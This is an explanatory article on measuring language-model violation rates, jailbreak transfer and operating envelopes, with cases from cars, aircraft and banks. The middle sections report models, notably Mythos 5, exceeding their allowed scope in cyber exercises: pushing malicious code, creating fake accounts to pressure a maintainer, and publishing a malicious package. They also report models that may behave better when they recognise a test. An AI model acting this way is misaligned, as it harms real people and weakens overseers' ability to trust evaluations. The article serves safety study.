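A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no violation. Over a large deployment, a violation can also become likely because many small probabilities add up, even if no prompt is especially bad.

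Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

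The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Developers can therefore use a forecast as a warning of a problem that the test didn't show, but it is too unreliable to serve as the upper bound *U*(*x*) in the envelope's definition. The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and ten prompts are very few for fitting a curve.

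Other methods make harmful responses to a single prompt easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by changing its activations, then sample responses from it. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original model is the average weight across all samples, with harmless responses counted as zero. If half the unsafe version's responses are harmful and their weights average two in a million, the estimate is one in a million. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harmful response that the original can give.

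Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that such methods give estimates without guarantees. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and search for harmful branches. The model assigns a probability to every branch, so the true probability of harm is at least the total for the harmful branches found so far. If the search finds three separate harmful responses with probabilities of 20, 5 and 1 in 100 million, the true probability is at least 26 in 100 million.

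This lower bound depends on the judge but not on sampling luck, and it assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling, which again requires millions of trials. Testers could average the lower bounds over a fixed pool of prompts to show that a condition lies outside an envelope, but not to show that it lies inside.

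### Average rates and worst cases

For ordinary users, the expected violation rate is the average across conditions, weighted by use. A condition that makes up 0.01% of use adds only 0.01 percentage points to that average, even if its violation rate is 100%. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies may find such a condition, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the largest violation rate *p*(*x*) among the conditions they can reach. Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt.

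The earlier example of a model with a violation rate of 0.5% in nine conditions and 20% in a tenth shows how far apart the two figures can be. The table assumes that 1% of ordinary use falls in the tenth condition and that an attacker's attempts are independent.

| | Ordinary use | Attacker, one attempt | Attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten conditions open | 0.70% | 20% | 89% |
| Tenth condition closed | 0.50% | 0.5% | 5% |

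Closing the tenth condition barely changes the rate for ordinary users, but it cuts the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts from 89% to 5%. A defender can therefore use a map to find dangerous conditions that are rarely used and can be closed with the least disruption to users.

The 5% holds only if the attacker sends requests like those in the test. If the attacker can reword them, the worst case is the maximum over every possible wording in every reachable condition, which no finite test can establish. A tester who tries 50 attacks learns how well the best of the 50 works, but a 51st may work better. The order of the conditions can also change under attack, as it did for the two collections of harmful requests in the role-play experiments. A map made with plain requests is a reasonable guide to where red teamers should start, but they also need to try some conditions that looked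 safe.

Picking the highest of many measured rates introduces a separate error. If 100 conditions all have a true violation rate of 1% and each gets 100 trials, the highest measured rate will most likely be 4%, although that condition is no worse than the others. A tester should rerun the conditions with the highest measured rates, using fresh trials, before deciding to close them.

Forecasts of the upper tail can help a defender estimate how much effort an attack takes. In the earlier table, someone who tries 100,000 prompts can expect to find one that works once in every 60 attempts. Sending that prompt 200 times would then have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each reply would need fewer attempts, so these numbers overstate the protection.

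### Reusing a map after the model changes

A developer who releases a new version must decide how much of the previous version's map still applies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models differ when nobody meant to change anything. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models trained on the same dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

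The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models. Each one answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. The table compares pairs of models. A jailbreak counts as reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten, and the correlations are corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

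| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | |

Most of the loss came from using a different pretraining run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce the original model's weaknesses, because small differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations build up during training. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.844 for repeats with the same seed and 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

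Rankings of attacks were similarly unstable. When one attack template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another run on the same data, but in only 2.2% of comparisons with a model from the same run.

Overall rates carried over better than individual weaknesses. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run on the same data. The second model failed to refuse them only about 7% less often than the first. The average over all the jailbreaks still varied by chance. A single model's rate typically differed from the long-run average for its dataset by 3.4 percentage points, far too much for an envelope with a limit of 1%.

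Testing a new version only on the prompts that broke the old one can therefore make it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer repeats pretraining on the same data and the new model is exactly as vulnerable as before. About 39% of the old model's reliable jailbreaks would no longer be reliable, and the test would not include jailbreaks that work only on the new model, so the new model would look safer. If the developer only reordered the safety training, about 25% of the old reliable jailbreaks would no longer be reliable. This may help explain why, in the OpenAI forecasts described earlier, prompts that had previously caused misbehavior did little better than chance at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink.

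After a new pretraining run, the old map can still help a tester decide which covariates to include and where to concentrate trials, but it can't show that any condition is inside the new model's envelope. If only the later training has changed, the old results are better evidence, though conditions near the limit need new trials with new prompts. The correlation of 0.984 probably overstates the similarity between real versions, since developers usually change the training content, not just its order.

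The study's largest models are also tiny by current standards, and it measured refusals, not harmful answers. The judge missed many refusals, so it put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, while human labels implied 28%. But when two of the researchers labeled responses from four models by hand, models from the same run still resembled each other more than models from different runs. The study varied prompts, not deployment settings, so it doesn't show whether the effect of prompting in Hindi or adding tools is more stable than the effect of a particular jailbreak.

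### Tests that the model recognizes

Whether a model treats its situation as a test is another covariate, which testers seldom control. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of tests and never violates the policy in those, but violates it 2% of the time otherwise. The measured violation rate will be 0.8%, which meets a 1% limit, but the rate in deployment will be 2%. A simulated test could also overstate the violation rate, because a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it treated them as real.

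Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model may also treat real systems as simulated. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the exercises deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports a total of 19 actions across all models, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions.

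In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people involved as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

### Replaying the incidents

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it took the maintainer for a simulated character, better evidence should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. Long tasks exceed a model's context, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was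 a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. For some of the six, the gap between answers and actions was less clear when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

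A tester who only asked Mythos 5 what the right action was would have predicted its behavior poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't know enough about the training to check.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a separate assessment of four incidents from other cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

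Anthropic first said the incidents happened because the models believed their targets were simulated, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified real systems after only 1% of its actions.

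The researchers also replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

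The timing of an instruction mattered too. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took afterwards.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A test that states the rule right before the decision would make the model look much safer than it is when the decision comes a few steps after the rule. For long tasks, the number of turns since the last safety instruction should therefore be one of the covariates.

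Both sets of incidents came from unusual conditions. UK AISI cautioned that its design choices had partly shaped the behavior and that the model configurations it tested were not commercially available. Anthropic considers similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't ask the model to carry out a cyberattack. Its earlier tests had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. That condition was therefore outside any operating envelope, but testers can mark a condition as untested only if they have thought of the covariate that defines it.

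### How often models recognize tests

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behavior was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and searched its reasoning for statements that the tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
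|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was right that the tool results were fabricated, so its 32% might not apply to a real network, but its instructions still ruled out the attacks. For the newer Claude models, the researchers worry that behavior in the test may have been better than it would be in deployment. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5's reasoning consider that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5.1 and the newer Opus models considered this much more often. The fall from 60% to almost zero could therefore reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both. GPT-5.5's 0% is also less reassuring than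 it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking.

In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rates for the same three models in AISI's exercises were 1% or less. The two tests counted different actions in different scenarios, so their results don't contradict each other. Mythos 5 had the highest rate of the three in both, but someone who used either test to predict the rate in a new setting could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

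How often a model recognizes a test is hard to measure. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, but its reasoning showed this recognition only 2% of the time. The 2% may miss recognition that the model never wrote down, and the 45% may include guesses prompted by the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a rate of about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, with higher rates in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test.

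A cautious tester can calculate the upper bound from only those trials in which the model showed no sign of recognizing a test. If the model showed signs of recognizing the test in 180 of 300 independent clean trials, the 95% bound rises from 1% to 2.5%. This is still imperfect because the two groups of trials can differ in other ways. For example, blatantly harmful requests may be easier both to refuse and to recognize as tests. Replaying the same task with only the cue changed avoids that problem.

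Testers can also make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that models could not reliably tell apart from deployment data. Another method is to take real user conversations and have a new model respond to them, as OpenAI did for its forecasts. This is harder for agents, because tools must be simulated wherever the new model acts differently from the old one, and the model may notice the simulation.

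## Stating, enforcing and revising the limits of use

A map of violation rates becomes useful when someone turns it into rules about where and how people may use the model. Engineers who certify aircraft and automated cars already do this. They state the conditions of use before a product enters service, decide what should happen outside those conditions, and revise them when new evidence arrives.

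### How engineers state conditions of use

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can fly safely. Flying too slowly stalls the wing, and pulling up too sharply at high speed can break it. Under US rules, the regulator's approval of a design, called a type certificate, includes operating limitations such as maximum speed and weight. Pilots must obey the limitations in the flight manual, so they apply to the operator as well as the manufacturer.

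Aircraft limits include margins. US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. They also require the maximum operating speed to be far enough below the highest design speed that pilots are very unlikely to reach the design speed by accident.

Reliability engineers define reliability as a system's ability to perform as required under stated conditions for a stated time. For a language model, the number of responses can replace time. A model with a violation rate of 1% has about a 0.004% chance of giving 1,000 independent responses without a violation. Calling such a model "99% safe" leaves out both the conditions and the amount of use.

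The standard SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain for automated cars. ISO 34503 sorts the domain's conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses nearly the same definition as SAE. It also requires that when a car leaves its domain, either a person takes over or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop. Manufacturers of driverless cars must describe the domain in their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

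Before applying to deploy most kinds of automated vehicle, a manufacturer must certify to the California DMV that it has driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. If those miles were independent and free of serious failures, they would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. Meeting the requirement is therefore better evidence that the manufacturer has tested throughout the domain than that serious failures are rare.

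### How Waymo's domain grew and shrank

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove on freeway sections closed for construction, and began bringing them back in July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In August, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a passenger safety plan for a larger domain, covering more of Northern and Southern California and a new type of vehicle.

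On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. In the two incidents behind the order, three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or an injury. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit instead of revoking it, and the cars kept running on city streets.

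The DMV could act without waiting for proof of harm because California's rules define an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if nobody restricts operations before an investigation can finish. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The corrections after the May incidents had evidently not been enough.

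The order excludes much more than construction zones, which were the DMV's main concern. A rule that excluded only those zones would have relied on the cars' ability to recognize them, which had just failed, whereas software can tell from a map whether a road is a freeway. Similarly, if a language model misuses a tool when a request has a hidden harmful purpose, a deployer who can't reliably detect that purpose may have to turn off the tool.

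Testers can run a language model outside its envelope with simulated tools and no real users, although the model may then detect that it is being tested. Waymo, by contrast, can't gather evidence on California's freeways while the state's order is in force, because the order covers testing as well as passenger service.

### Khlaaf's proposal for AI systems

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. The proposal describes each deployment using five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race and language, and the assets at risk. Deployers can add others, and for a language model they would need to add context length.

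Assessors go through the combinations of categories and write down what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented some groups, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. The entry records the trigger, the people affected and the likely harm, along with a severity rating of "critical" and a frequency rating of "probable". Engineers then keep adding safeguards and rating the hazard again until the remaining risk is acceptable.

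Hazards depend on use, so assessors have to do this separately for each application. This is why Khlaaf considers the risk of a general-purpose model intractable to evaluate until someone narrows its domain.

How far this conclusion holds depends on how well results carry over from one use to another, and the evidence on tools, personas and scaffolds shows that they often carry over badly. But some hazards, such as help with building a biological weapon, are serious in almost any deployment, and a general test can reveal them. Failing such a test is good grounds for keeping a model out of many uses at once, but each deployer still needs to test a model that passes in its own use.

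Khlaaf also argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause failures. This argument counts against measuring violation rates at all. Hardware parts fail at random as they wear out, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. But software failures are systematic, meaning the same trigger causes the same failure until someone changes the design.

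However, a model doesn't have to fail at random to have a violation rate. The randomness comes from which requests users send and which response the model samples. If a model always fails when a certain phrase appears, its violation rate is the share of requests that contain the phrase. That rate is valid only for that pool of requests and could rise sharply if the phrase became popular. The objection is a good reason to state the pool and to look for the cause of each violation, since one repair might remove many of them. The rate is still worth measuring, and Khlaaf's own method requires an estimate of how likely each hazard is, which the 2023 proposal leaves as an open problem.

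### A limits table for a bank

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer questions about savings and investments, but its policy forbids personal investment advice. The bank expects 20,000 questions a month and decides it can find and correct up to 200 violations, so it limits the violation rate to 1%.

Moving money without the customer's consent is much worse, so the bank sets a separate limit of 0.01% for such transfers. Showing that a model meets this limit would take about 30,000 trials in each condition, with no failures, so the bank instead installs software that blocks each transfer until the customer confirms it in the app. Testers then need to check that software, which is simpler than the model and behaves the same way in every language.

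For investment advice, the bank accepts a condition only if its 95% upper bound is at most 0.5%, half the limit. The margin allows for labeling errors, changes in what customers ask, and mistakes in detecting the condition. The bank's testers use independent prompts from its own records and get these invented results:

| Condition | Violations | Upper bound | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no account access, up to 32,000 tokens | 0 in 1,000 | 0.30% | Supported |
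| Spanish, no account access, up to 32,000 tokens | 1 in 1,000 | 0.47% | Supported |
| English, account access, up to 32,000 tokens | 4 in 1,000 | 0.91% | Employee approves each reply |
| Spanish, account access, up to 32,000 tokens | 0 in 300 | 0.99% | Turn off account access |
| English, no account access, 32,000 to 128,000 tokens | 15 in 1,000 | 2.3% | Start a new conversation |
| Everything else | Not tested | 100% | Hand over to an employee |

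For the two conditions with account access, the upper bound on the violation rate is below 1% but above the bank's stricter limit of 0.5%. Spanish with account access produced no violations, so it may only need a fresh test of 598 trials without a violation. If the true rate for English with account access is the observed 0.4%, the bank would need about 29,000 trials for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.5%, so paying employees to check the replies may be the better choice.

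The written limits should also name the model version, system prompt, tools, policy and source of the test prompts, because they hold only for that combination. The size of the margin is a judgment. Halving the limit allows for small errors, but not for a model that behaves well only because it recognizes tests.

### Detecting departures and falling back

Stating limits does not stop users from crossing them. A customer may switch from English to Hindi mid-conversation without having read any list of supported languages. The bank's software therefore has to confirm before each reply that the conversation is still within the limits. It can count tokens exactly and check whether account access is on, but it needs a classifier to identify the language, and the classifier can make mistakes.

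Suppose 5% of messages are in unsupported languages and the classifier catches 98% of them. Then 0.1% of all messages reach the model in an untested language. Even if every one of them leads to a violation, the overall violation rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points, which is within the bank's margin. Accidental crossings are therefore tolerable if they are rare or the software catches most of them. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who will keep looking for messages that the classifier gets wrong.

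The system also needs something safe to do when it detects use outside its limits. A car can usually stop, but a language model can't always safely refuse to continue. A user in distress may need to talk to a person, and an agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave both copies incomplete. Useful fallbacks include turning off tools, asking for approval, shortening the history and handing the conversation to a person. Each fallback is also an operating condition, so testers should run it before anyone relies on it. Handing over to an employee at night, for example, works only if someone is on duty.

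### Whether models stay within their assigned task

Topic and intent are harder to detect than language or length. Many deployers use the system prompt to list what the model may discuss, and rely on the model to refuse the rest. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts for 21 narrow roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behavior and gave examples of correct refusals.

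For each job, the researchers sent 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 general knowledge questions outside it. They also had a language model rewrite the out-of-scope questions to look relevant to the job while still asking for the same thing. The table shows the English-language results for six of the models.

| Model | Answered in-scope questions | Refused plain out-of-scope questions | Refused disguised ones |
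|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Llama-3.3-70B answered almost every disguised out-of-scope question, so a system prompt alone would barely limit its use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did far better, although the researchers report that further rewriting got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an out-of-scope coding question. The out-of-scope questions were harmless, so these figures measure how well the models stayed within scope and are weak evidence of how often a model would do harm outside it.

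Answering one out-of-scope question also made Llama-3.3-70B more likely to answer others. On a human resources job, it refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one. A deployer who detects a departure from scope should therefore consider starting a new conversation instead of declining one message and carrying on.

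Lei and colleagues also tried following each user message with an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3-70B then refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still answered 98.3% of in-scope ones. But in Hindi, the same instruction reduced the share of in-scope questions that Mistral 24B answered from 66.6% to 18.6%. Adding an instruction to enforce the limits changes the conditions the model operates under, so the instruction needs testing in every supported language.

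### A mathematical bound on off-topic answers

Refusal tests show how a model handled the prompts that testers tried. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) sought a bound that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker can't influence it directly.

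The main model first writes a response *y* to the prompt *x*. Let *L*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the main model gives this response, *G*(*y*) the guide's probability for the same text, and *N* its length in tokens. VALID releases the response only if

log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *k* · *N*

where the deployer chooses *k*. If the response fails this check, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the system abstains. A response that the main model finds likely but the guide finds very unlikely is probably off-topic, so it fails.

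A response can pass only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). With up to *T* attempts, the whole system's probability of giving the response, *M*(*y*|*x*), therefore satisfies

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

for every prompt. The right side doesn't contain *x*, so no jailbreak can raise it.

Suppose an off-topic response has 20 tokens and the guide gives them an average probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰, per token. Then *G*(*y*) is 2⁻²⁰⁰. If *k* is 5 and *T* is 1, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. For an on-topic response of the same length with an average probability of 1 in 8 per token, the formula gives 2⁴⁰. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict that response.

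The bound applies to one exact response at a time, so it is weaker than it may sound. Emde and colleagues suggest that a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is enough for a single forbidden text, but if there were 1,000 such texts, each as likely as the bound allows, the deployer could see about 315 forbidden responses a year. Off-topic answers can take far more than 1,000 forms, and the researchers acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all of them is impractical. They instead report the largest bound among the off-topic answers in a test set.

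In a medical test, they used Llama-3-8B as the main model and treated answers about subjects such as geography as off-topic. The strictness of the bound affected how many correct medical answers got through:

| Largest bound for an off-topic test answer | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| No bound | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The guide doesn't receive the question, so it can't check whether an answer fits it. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax assistant asked how often to file a return, but the same assistant might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues add that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice could pass as medical text. VALID can help keep a model on its subject, but the deployer still needs measured violation rates within that subject.

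### Separate guarantees for agents

Agents face conditions that no one can check from the request alone. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers of checks that use information from different stages of a task. Each layer has a contract stating what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with some probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

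In their example, a care robot is told to visit three residents' rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's request and the home's rules, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The second checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third monitors the robot's movements and makes it wait when a resident steps into its path.

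The second layer serves as a limits table while the agent is running. It also sets how much freedom the agent has, including which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, it can remove tools or shorten that time. If the agent leaves its domain, it can restrict the plan or call a person. A layer like this could remove a bank agent's account access when a conversation grows too long.

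If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three do is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

whether or not their failures are related. Three layers at 99% give at least 97%. Bensalem and colleagues also offer a second lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, but this one can be too high. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of tasks and never fail separately. The task is then safe 90% of the time. The first bound gives 70%, which is cautious but valid, while the second gives 100%. A certifier should use the first, especially if several layers run on the same language model and may fail together.

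Bensalem and colleagues argue that covering all three kinds of safety requires at least three separate checks, but they present no experiment with the full system. The argument is most convincing for robots, which have to control physical movement. The third layer's role in a chatbot is less clear. They also note that the probabilities are hard to estimate, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, and that a very cautious layer could make the system safe by blocking everything. Tests with matched harmless tasks would reveal such overblocking.

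### Publishing, monitoring and retesting

Deployers can't write good limits without results from developers. The separate test results in Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are useful, but they don't give the violation rate for a combination such as Spanish with account access. Deployers also can't check OpenAI's relative improvements for long conversations against a fixed limit. A table showing the number of violations and trials for each combination of language, conversation length and tool access would help deployers more than another average.

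The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers parts of the process. Developers who follow it must document a model's intended uses, the kinds of systems it can become part of, and the maximum size of its inputs. For models that pose systemic risk, they must also set safety margins, monitor the models after release, and update their report when important changes undermine the earlier assessment.

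NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organizations to measure performance in conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results generalize. It also asks them to monitor the system in use and show that it can fail safely beyond its limits. The framework doesn't set a maximum violation rate or list the conditions to test, so a company could follow it without publishing an operating envelope.

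Monitoring works better if the deployer decides in advance which results will trigger action. Suppose the bank's employees review 1,000 randomly chosen replies a month in a supported condition, and the bank restricts the condition if they find seven or more violations. If the true rate is 0.3%, the bank would restrict the condition by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, the bank would have about an 87% chance of detecting the rise within the first month. Serious harms need a stricter rule, and a single confirmed case may be enough to close a condition.

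The limits also need review whenever the bank changes the system prompt, tools or scaffold, or the developer retrains the model. Bensalem and colleagues expect the structure of their contracts to still hold when the model changes, but not the probabilities, which testers must estimate again from new runs.

It should be easier to disallow a condition of use than to allow it again. If customers start receiving investment advice when account access is on, the bank can turn off that access the same day and look for the cause afterwards. Before the bank restores it, testers should try new prompts as well as the ones that exposed the problem, because engineers will have designed the repair around the failures they had already seen.
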